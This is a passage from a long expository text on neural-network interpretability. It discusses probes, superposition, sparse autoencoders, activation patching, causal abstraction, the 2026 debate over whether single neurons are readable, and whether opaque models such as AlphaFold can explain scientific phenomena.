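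The students could recognise snow in the explanations, and they knew that it was irrelevant to the species. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tried harder cases by planting shortcuts that a user would not know to look for. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective at revealing these shortcuts, especially ones that are hard to see in a map, such as a blurred background. The maps also sometimes suggested a shortcut that the network was not using. A map that shows no shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the network uses none.

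### Do explanations help people?

An explanation may be faithful but useless to its reader. Its usefulness can be tested by asking people to predict what a model will do after they study explanations of its earlier outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five methods this way, using models that classified text or tables of personal data. LIME clearly helped with the tables, and a method that compares a case with typical examples helped people predict how a changed input would affect the output. The study found no clear benefit from the other methods. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

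In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with saliency maps and more than 1,000 participants. Some maps helped people notice that a network was using the background to distinguish huskies from wolves, and helped them learn how another network classified leaves. None of the maps helped people predict a network's mistakes on ImageNet. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, which is much more useful when the network relies on the wrong part of the image than when it relies on the right object but misclassifies it.

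Explanations face a harder test when people must use them to correct a model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the cases came with a model's predictions, and a random half of the clinicians also saw maps of the parts of the X-ray that supposedly influenced the model. They deliberately biased some of the models, for example to overdiagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

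| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without a model |
|---|---|
| Predictions of a normal model | +2.9 points |
| Predictions of a normal model, with maps | +4.4 points |
| Predictions of a biased model | −11.3 points |
| Predictions of a biased model, with maps | −9.1 points |

The maps for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed the fault. But the maps reduced the harm by only about two points, which could easily have been due to chance. About two thirds of the clinicians had not known that such models could be systematically biased. Better training might make the maps more useful, although the experiment did not test this.

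## Examining and changing a network's internal activity

Extracted rules and attribution scores mostly relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Researchers can also study what happens in between, because they can record the activity of every unit and set any unit to any value. Neuroscientists can do neither with a whole brain. This research is now called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities.

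### Hidden units in the 1980s

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "mother", the network had to name the relative. Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, and it got at least three of the other four right.

Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated who was Italian or who was old. But the 24 units for people fed into just six hidden units, and Hinton could tell from the weights what some of these had learned. One mainly separated the English from the Italians, another responded differently to each generation, and a third distinguished the two branches of a family. These distinctions help with the task, since a person's mother has the same nationality and comes from the generation above.

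NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to read English aloud, was harder to analyse. It had 80 hidden units, and several were active for any given letter, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg looked at patterns across all the hidden units. They calculated the average pattern for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as *c* pronounced as in "cat", and grouped the pairings whose patterns were most alike. Vowels and consonants formed two completely separate groups. Vowel pairings with the same letter were close together, while consonant pairings were grouped more by sound.

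Three networks with different random starting weights ended up with entirely different weights but nearly the same groups. This partly answers Green's complaint that a modeller cannot explain why unit 123 exists. The organisation of the whole layer is not an accident of the starting weights, although an individual unit's role may be.

In *What connectionist models learn*, Hanson and Burr (1990) argued that the distinctive strength of networks was that researchers could use them to study how learning and representation affect each other. They analysed several large networks to demonstrate this. Such analyses partly provided what McCloskey wanted, an account of what a trained network had learned. But a grouping that an analyst finds in the hidden units may play no part in producing the output. Consonants that sound alike need similar outputs, so almost any network that pronounces them correctly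 may have similar hidden patterns for them, however it computes the pronunciation.

### Reading information with a probe

Researchers now more often choose a quantity first, then train a probe to read it from a network's internal activity. A linear probe, such as those that read forces and ellipses from the networks trained on orbits, uses a weighted sum of the units' activity. The researcher chooses the weights that give the best estimates on some examples, then measures the probe's accuracy on others.

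A probe is itself a predictive model, so its accuracy raises the same problem as the network's accuracy. Suppose one hidden unit in a hospital's neural network copies the patient's age, but all of that unit's outgoing connections have a weight of zero. A probe could read the age perfectly from that unit, even though the unit has no effect on the network's prediction.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences chosen so that verb tense could not help. Probes could still identify the tense much better than chance.

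A probe may also learn the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this with probes that identify a word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be 17 and "ran" always 4. Because the labels were random, a probe could get them right only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

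On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both identified about 97% of parts of speech correctly. The linear probe's selectivity was about 26 percentage points, but the hidden-layer probe's was less than 5, because it could memorise most of the random labels. Its accuracy is therefore poor evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but considerably more selective, so which layer appears to represent parts of speech better depends on the measure used.

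High selectivity still doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by removing from a network's activity everything that a linear probe could use to read a property, then checking whether the network became worse at predicting words. A probe's accuracy in reading a property poorly predicted how much removing that property affected the network's word prediction.

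### Superposition

Hinton's six hidden units had fairly clear roles, but researchers who looked at single units in larger networks often found that they responded to several seemingly unrelated things. They call such units polysemantic. For example, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions units in vision networks that respond to both poetry and dice.

A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to put them in. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being about dice, and a network represents it as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across units. Two units have room for only two directions at right angles, but they can hold three features with some interference:

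- Feature A is the direction (1, 0).
- Feature B is the direction (−0.5, 0.87).
- Feature C is the direction (−0.5, −0.87).

To measure how strongly a feature is present, the network multiplies each unit's activity by the feature's value for that unit and adds the results. If only A is present, the measurements are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Many units replace negative values with zero, which gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network still detects the right two features, but at half their true strength.

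So superposition works well when features rarely occur together, which is true of most specific topics. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements when each feature is rare. The first unit in the example responds to all three features, with different signs, so it would be hard to interpret on its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

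If a network stores features in superposition, a researcher needs to recover their directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. It takes the activity x of one layer of the original network and works as follows:

1. It turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f, none of them negative.
2. It tries to reconstruct x by multiplying each number in f by a direction of its own and adding up the results.
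3. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the numbers in f: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets how heavy the penalty is.

The penalty makes most of the numbers zero for any one input. The researcher then looks at the texts that produce a high value for one number and tries to name the feature. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in one of its Claude models that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set the feature to a very high value, the model started writing that it was the bridge.

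An autoencoder's reconstruction of a network's activity leaves out a lot, even though the bridge is a striking example. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing a language model's real activity at one layer with a reconstruction usually makes its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A small reconstruction error can therefore hide a large loss of ability, though autoencoders have improved since 2024.

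A good reconstruction is also weak evidence that the features are real. In *stefanhex s shortform*, stefanhex tried a much simpler method that sorts patterns of activity into clusters and replaces each pattern with the average of its cluster. This method does not assume that activity is a sum of features, yet it explained 72 to 87% of the variation, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders, though less than better ones. stefanhex calls this a weekend experiment and thinks it counts neither for nor against sparse autoencoders, which seems right, but the result means that researchers need other evidence that a network's activity is made of features.

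*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. One possible reason is that the features reflect structure already in the text. If a word such as "bridge" always produces a distinctive input, even random weights will mostly preserve the distinction, and the autoencoder will find a feature for bridges. Some features of trained models clearly reflect what the model has learned, but the usual summary scores don't separate them from features that come straight from the text.

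*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues against the view that features represented as directions account for everything in a network's activity. It accepts the weaker claim that networks probably represent some properties this way.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a network uses some piece of internal activity by changing that activity and seeing how the output changes. In an ablation, they remove the activity of a unit or group of units. They can set the activity to zero, but the unit may never normally take that value, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Many researchers therefore use the unit's average activity.

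Activation patching is more specific, because it replaces a component's activity with what the same component did for another input. Take these two sentences for a language model to complete:

- "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The right completion is "Mary" for the first sentence and "John" for the second. A researcher runs the model on both, then runs it on the second again with one component's activity copied from the first. If the model had preferred "Mary" to "John" by 3 units on the first sentence and by −3 on the second, and the copied activity moves the preference to 0, the component has transferred half of the difference:

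effect = (patched − second) / (first − second) = (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues used methods of this kind to find out how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes such sentences. The model has 144 attention heads, which are components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. The team found a circuit, meaning a part of the network that does a particular job, made up of 26 heads. In outline, the circuit works in three steps:

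1. When the model reaches the second "John", some heads detect that this name has occurred before.
2. Other heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. The last group of heads, the name movers, then attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output.

To test the circuit, the team replaced all activity outside it with the average activity from sentences in which no name was repeated. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. On average, the full model gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

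The team also ablated all three main name movers, which by this account do the last step. The preference fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had been contributing little compensated. Someone who ran only this ablation would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered. An ablation shows what the rest of the network can do without a component, which may differ from what the component does when it is present.

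Patching can also mislead in the opposite way, by making an irrelevant direction look important. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how this happens. Suppose one hidden unit is 1 for "Mary" and 0 for "John" but has no effect on the output. A second unit would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. A researcher patches the direction that combines the two units equally, copying it from a "Mary" sentence into a "John" sentence. The activity changes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the output changes because the second unit is no longer 0. The direction therefore seems to carry the name to the output, although neither unit normally does.

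### Does the network follow this algorithm?

The three steps of the circuit form a small algorithm. Causal abstraction is a more systematic way to test whether a network follows an algorithm. A high-level algorithm matches a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network, and if intervening on a variable and on its corresponding part has corresponding effects. Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts (2021) introduced a test for this match in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* and illustrated it with the example of adding three numbers.

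The algorithm adds x and y to get P, then adds z to P. Here are two networks, each with two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and an output that adds them:

- In Network A, h₁ is x + y and h₂ is z.
- In Network B, h₁ is x and h₂ is y + z.

Both networks always give the right sum, so we can't tell them apart by testing their accuracy. To test the hypothesis that h₁ corresponds to P, we give each network the numbers 1, 2 and 3, but set h₁ to the value it has for the numbers 4, 5 and 7. In the algorithm, the same change sets P to 9, so the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12.

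| | Answer for 1, 2, 3 | Value of h₁ copied from 4, 5, 7 | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 6 | 9 (as P) | 12 |
| Network A | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Network B | 6 | 4 | 9 |

Network A passes and Network B fails. In practice, researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's, a score called interchange-intervention accuracy.

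### Causes in the network and causes in the world

The theorem about neural causal models shows that observations of the world almost never determine the effects of interventions. These effects are much easier to determine in a trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network and its inputs as a structural causal model in which every equation is known. There are no unrecorded confounders, and researchers can run any experiment as often as they like without harming anyone. If patching a unit changes the output, then the unit causally affects the output for those inputs.

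The causes a researcher finds by changing a network's internal activity are causes of the network's output. Suppose someone had found a unit for asthma in one of the pneumonia networks, and switching it on had lowered the predicted risk of death. This would have been strong evidence that the network treated asthma as a sign of low risk, and the team would not have had to infer this by a weaker method. But it would have given no reason to think that asthma protects patients, or that patients with asthma would survive at home.

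Even so, the doctors would have had something specific to check. The team also worried that the network had learned similar patterns nobody knew about. Examining the network's internal activity would have helped with that only if somebody thought to look for each pattern or could read the network's features without knowing in advance what they were.

### Different explanations that pass the same tests

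A network can also pass a test of causal abstraction for two different algorithms. Network C has three hidden units that copy x, y and z, and an output that adds all three. One hypothesis is that the network adds x and y first, and that the first two hidden units together represent x + y. If we run the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replace the values of those two units with their values from a run on 4, 5 and 7, it outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as this hypothesis predicts. A rival hypothesis is that the network adds y and z first. If we replace the values of the last two units instead, it outputs 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, as the rival hypothesis predicts. Both hypotheses pass every test of this kind, although the network adds all three numbers in a single step.

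Redundant parts cause the same problem for circuits. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output switches on if either unit is on. Either unit alone is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour, so there are two smallest circuits and no reason to prefer one. Ablating only one unit doesn't change the output, so a careless researcher could also conclude that neither is involved.

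In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. Many incompatible circuits remained even when the researchers kept only those that were faithful and as small as possible.

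In the addition example, each variable corresponds to one or two hidden units, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated correspondences. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the correspondence can be any function, then under fairly general assumptions, almost any algorithm matches almost any network.

If a network's activity differs for every input, a complicated enough function can identify the input from the activity and calculate x + y itself. It can then select activity that makes the network output the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on the task with Mary and John. They found correspondences that reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy in language models with random weights, which cannot complete the sentences correctly.

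Most researchers respond by allowing only simple correspondences, such as linear ones, which excludes the worst cases. The conclusion then depends on an assumption about how networks store information, and the restricted test will miss anything stored in a more complicated way.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity predicted what the photographs showed. A scan measures thousands of places, and when researchers test that many without correcting for the number of tests, some will seem predictive by chance.

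*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports the same kind of mistake with a neural network. The language model BERT was given random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews, and its internal activity was tested for correlations with whether a review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual significance test, and a probe did better than chance. Most of the correlations would disappear after a standard correction, but the probe's success may be genuine. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe could learn which patterns come from words like "awful".

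The paper therefore recommends comparing every finding with an explicit alternative. To test whether training produced a result, for instance, a researcher can give the network random weights 20 times and repeat the whole analysis each time. If the trained network's result beats all 20, the chance of this happening when training makes no difference is 1 in 21, or a little under 5%. The researcher can also shuffle the labels, randomise a single block of the network, or use a copy saved partway through training. None of these controls requires retraining the network. Few other sciences can make such controls so easily, and neuroscientists, for example, cannot randomise a brain's connections and scan it again.

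Beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. In the example with two redundant units, each circuit would easily beat a random network, and the researcher would still have two explanations. The paper considers this lack of identifiability the deeper problem and gives two reasons for it. With methods that only read activity, such as probes, many models fit the same data. Stricter limits on what counts as an explanation help with this. With methods that intervene, several mechanisms may each be enough to produce the behaviour, so researchers need more varied interventions.

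One proposal is that researchers specify which questions about the network an explanation should answer, what form the explanation may take and how they will measure its errors. Whether one explanation is better than another is then an objective matter. If several are equally good, the researchers should report all of them.

Mechanistic realists think that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that researchers should try to find it. The paper argues that they need identifiability more than anyone, because without it they cannot know that they have found the right algorithm. Other researchers would choose the simplest explanation that fits. Scientists in other fields routinely do this, but it gives no reason to choose between two redundant units that are equally simple.

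A pragmatist could accept both explanations of Network C, since each correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes the units it covers. The explanations conflict only if read as claims about the order in which the network adds. Accepting both is reasonable for an engineer who wants to adjust the network's behaviour, but it is less helpful to a psychologist who hopes to learn from a network whether people retrieve a past tense or construct it.

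### Circuits in a commercial model

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied similar methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced parts of the model with readable features, traced how these affected one another for a particular prompt, and tested their findings by changing features in the original model.

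The model output "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing suggested that it first activated features for Texas and then used them to find the capital. When the team replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This change shows that the step through Texas matters, although the tracing also found some evidence of a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin.

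To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other calculated that its last digit was 5 from the 6 and the 9. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Its correct answer and sensible explanation did not show what the network had computed.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successful cases, and even these describe only part of what happens inside the network.

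In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied how the same model predicts when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model receives text in chunks, not individual characters, so it has to add up the chunks' lengths. The researchers found that it represents the total as a position along a curve in its activity. Attention heads rotate this curve in a way that reveals how much room is left on the line. A sparse autoencoder had split the curve into separate features, each for a range of lengths.

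The team changed the count inside the model to confirm this. They also used their account to find sequences of characters that make the model miscount. This is especially good evidence because the account predicted errors that nobody had looked for before. The work also suggests that a list of separate features can miss the structure that connects them.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

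Most of this work assumes that single hidden units, usually called neurons in large models, are too tangled to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption is mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at the startup Goodfire, had helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition.

The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because almost any two things have something in common, so an explanation thought up after seeing the responses to cats and cars needs to fit other cases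 too.

Cammarata offers recursive generalisation as another explanation for neurons that seem to detect several unrelated things. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy" as well, and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training might think it had combined unrelated things at random.

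Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. This is good evidence that neurons need not become hard to interpret when a network runs out of capacity, but weaker evidence about the original network, since the new one may have learned something different. When he retrained the original design, he found that its least interpretable neurons had come to respond to closely related things.

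He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles. He calls the audit preliminary and says the figures depend on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one job.

Many readers compared the 90% with the 1.7% that Cammarata's project at OpenAI had reported in 2023. As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the two figures are not directly comparable. The older one came from a different model, GPT-2 XL, and used a stricter criterion. It counted the 5,203 neurons, out of about 307,000, for which another model could write a short explanation that captured over half the variation in their activity. Cammarata has since examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and, as Hindustan Times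 reports, estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. The network had not changed, so the increase from 1.7% must come from better tools, a looser criterion or both.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Chris Potts of Stanford, who helped develop causal abstraction, considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

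A companion paper in November replaced some of these judgements with tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each piece of text through a few of its many groups of neurons. They had AI agents write a description of each neuron and then checked what the descriptions could do:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time.
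- The researchers removed a neuron's strong activity and replaced it with activity predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- Agents used the descriptions to write new text that made the neurons respond more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text. Hardly any random passages mention Colorado, so a neuron for Colorado is easy to predict on such a test. It would be harder to tell passages that activate the neuron from similar ones that don't. The other two results are more persuasive, because a description that merely sounded plausible would be unlikely to repair the network or produce record activity. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic but find that even these usually have only a few roles.

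They also found that most neurons matter little at any one moment. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activity in the selected groups, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post by inneratom-ai (2026), tested whether this holds for 23 other models by measuring how many neurons each needed for each piece of text to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed, which matters more to anyone who has to interpret the neurons, rose about twentyfold.

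None of this shows that superposition is absent. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which pass their results to later layers through a shared channel only 1,600 numbers wide. If most of those neurons each have their own meaning, the channel has to carry far more meanings than it has dimensions, which is superposition by definition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the general point in its title. Cammarata's evidence is fairly strong on a different question, whether neurons group things together arbitrarily.

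The labels also explain only part of how a network works. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. He may not be contradicting Cammarata, because a readable label for one neuron explains only a small part of what millions of neurons do together. Nanda similarly worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron that detects pointed objects could do something quite different in combination with others, and researchers could not tell this from its label.

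## What accurate networks contribute to scientific explanation

Scientists use large neural networks to study proteins, galaxies and courts, but researchers understand only a small part of how these networks work. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether a scientist can learn why something happens from a model that nobody fully understands.

### Two cultures of statistics

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman compared nature to a box that turns inputs into an output. Statisticians in one culture assume what is in the box, for example that the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They estimate the weights from data, check how well the model fits, and interpret the weights as facts about nature. Statisticians in the other culture treat the contents of the box as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts the output well on held-out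 data. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second.

Breiman argued that conclusions drawn from a model's weights are about the model, and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates nature badly. One of his examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients to predict who would survive. Logistic regression, the usual method, was wrong in 17.4% of cases, while a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, was wrong in 12.3%. Different measurements also appeared important in the two models, and Breiman thought the more accurate model was the better guide.

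The statistician David Cox replied to Breiman that scientists often need predictions for conditions unlike those in their data, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used fewer X-rays. Accuracy on held-out data is weak evidence that a model will predict well under such conditions. Breiman gave a good reason to distrust the weights of a simple model that predicts badly, but accurate predictions don't show that a model's internals match the process that produced the data.

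### Why a false model can predict better

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, showed that a false model can predict better than the true one, even when the true one is available. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = random variation + bias² + estimation variance

A model's prediction error comes from bias, estimation variance, and random variation that no model can remove. Bias is how far the model's predictions would be off on average if researchers fitted it to many different samples. Estimation variance is how much its predictions would vary from one sample to the next. A scientist who wants to explain something tries to remove the bias, while someone who only wants good predictions tries to make the total error as small as possible, and may accept some bias to reduce the variance.

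Suppose a crop's yield depends strongly on watering and slightly on a fertiliser. Half the plots get the fertiliser, regardless of how much water they get. Fertilised plots yield 0.2 units more than the average and the others 0.2 less, and the random variation has a variance of 1. A model that ignores the fertiliser has a bias of 0.2 on every plot, which adds 0.04 to its squared error. A model that includes the fertiliser has no bias, but estimating the effect from n plots with noisy yields adds 1/n to its squared error.

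| Number of plots | Error from ignoring the fertiliser | Error from estimating its effect | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.0625 | The false model |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Neither |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 | The true model |

With 16 plots, a researcher who keeps the model that predicts better will tend to drop fertiliser from the model and may conclude that it has no effect. Shmueli points out that this is most likely when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the missing effect is weak or the causes are closely correlated.

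Collecting data from more plots solves this problem, because it reduces the estimation variance. But more observations cannot distinguish the two coin systems, which always produce identical data.

Shmueli also thinks that scientists lose something by neglecting prediction. She and a colleague searched 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals and found only seven with proper predictive modelling or testing. The other papers lacked, among other things, a benchmark for their theories. Suppose that guessing the average gives a squared error of 100, the best theory gives 40, and a network with the same inputs gives 30. The theory then accounts for 60 of the 70 points known to be removable, so a better theory based on those inputs might not predict much better. If the network's error were 5, the theory would be missing more than a third of what is predictable. The Centaur team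 used their network similarly to improve a simple model of people's choices.

### Is opacity the problem?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a network. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the network to the phenomenon.

Sullivan compares neural networks with a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two types of coin on a checkerboard represent people of two races, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. The board ends up segregated, although a coin can be in the minority without moving. We can learn from this without knowing which coin moved when, or whether a person or a computer moved it. The model only showed how segregation *could* arise from mild preferences. Later studies of real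 people's preferences provided some evidence that it actually does.

She then considers three networks that are about equally opaque:

- **Skin cancer.** One network identifies melanomas in photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link is strong.
- **Future illness.** A network called Deep Patient predicts many diseases from medical records. It seems to rely partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so it is unclear how much it reveals about the diseases themselves.
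- **Sexual orientation.** Given five photographs of each person from dating websites, a third network distinguished gay from straight men with an AUC of 0.91, and women with 0.83. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for such photographs, so the link to hormones is very weak.

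The first network helps doctors understand the most, and the third provides the least understanding of its subject. Because the networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the difference must come from the links.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this comparison shows only that links matter. If three plants get equally little light and the best-watered one grows tallest, it doesn't follow that light is unimportant. They also reject the comparison with Schelling, because he chose the rule for moving his coins and could state it in a sentence, while a network's rules come from training and nobody can state them so briefly.

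Räz and Beisbart accept that an opaque network can give scientists useful hints, or a better overview of which things occur together. But they think understanding why something happens requires something close to a correct explanation, and that scientists cannot get one from a network without knowing more about how it works. The network may predict well for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia networks did.

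Räz and Beisbart reply to the objection that the asthma pattern is just another weak link between a model and the world. They argue that weak links can't be neatly separated from opacity, and the skin cancer example supports them. Medical knowledge about moles is relevant only if the network uses the mole to classify the image, but it may rely on dermatologists' ink marks instead. Somebody has to examine the network to find out which it uses. Sullivan's strongest example therefore depends on reducing the network's opacity, at least a little.

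They suggest, less convincingly, that theorems limiting how badly a network can do on new cases would make it less likely that the network relies on misleading correlations. But the usual theorems concern new cases from the same source as the training data, and the asthma pattern was accurate for those.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan expects too much of networks. In Jensen's view, a network reveals that some facts are informative about others, but leaves scientists uncertain about the causal mechanism that connects them. This makes it a phenomenological model, which, like Kepler's ellipses, describes what happens without giving the mechanism. *Machine learning and theory-ladenness* (2026) makes a similar comparison and argues that people build such models mostly without using theories from the field they are studying.

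By contrast, Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, treats networks as highly idealised toy models like Schelling's. Jensen's comparison seems to fit most networks better, because Schelling deliberately built a possible mechanism into his model, whereas Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, describes machine-learning models as driven by data rather than by a theory or hypothesis.

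How much the network's opacity matters also depends on whether scientists use it to measure something, to propose a hypothesis or to confirm one, because these uses require different evidence.

### Measuring with a network

A network can work like a measuring instrument, estimating something hard to record from something easy to record. It needs to be calibrated by comparing its estimates with independent measurements of the same quantity, under the conditions in which people will use it. Nobody has to know how the instrument works; people made good use of thermometers long before physicists understood heat. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) makes the related point that a demand for interpretability is often a demand for confidence that a method will generalise beyond its training data and cope with systematic errors.

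AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, is the most successful example. A protein is a folded chain of these small molecules. AlphaFold compares the sequence with those of related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. AlphaFold's designers trained it on shapes that laboratories had already measured.

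AlphaFold 2 has been unusually well calibrated against experiment. In 2020 it won by a wide margin in a regular contest where teams predict the shapes of proteins whose measured structures are not yet public. In 2024, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions directly with data from X-ray experiments. Many matched remarkably closely, but even some very high-confidence predictions differed from the data. The researchers recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses and still checking them by experiment when the details matter.

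Whether AlphaFold also explains folding depends on which question about folding is being asked. Biologists have traditionally distinguished three problems: which forces determine a protein's final shape, how to predict that shape from the sequence, and how the chain reaches it so quickly. The committee that awarded the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry credited AlphaFold's developers with solving the prediction problem.

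Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane (2022) compared experimental data on how proteins fold with the intermediate shapes that AlphaFold 2 and other programs produce while predicting a structure. The shapes contained some information about the folding process, but predicted it less well than simple facts such as the length of the protein chain. The steps AlphaFold 2 takes to reach a structure are therefore not a good account of how the protein folds.

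James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov (2022) gave AlphaFold candidate shapes for a protein without any information about related proteins, and it was very good at identifying the ones closest to the true shape. They concluded that it had learned an approximation to the energy of a folded protein, which physical forces tend to make as low as possible. This suggests that AlphaFold has learned something relevant to an explanation, but biologists cannot yet work out from that approximation what particular forces do, so it does not yet give them the explanation.

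### A network that learned the standard universe too well

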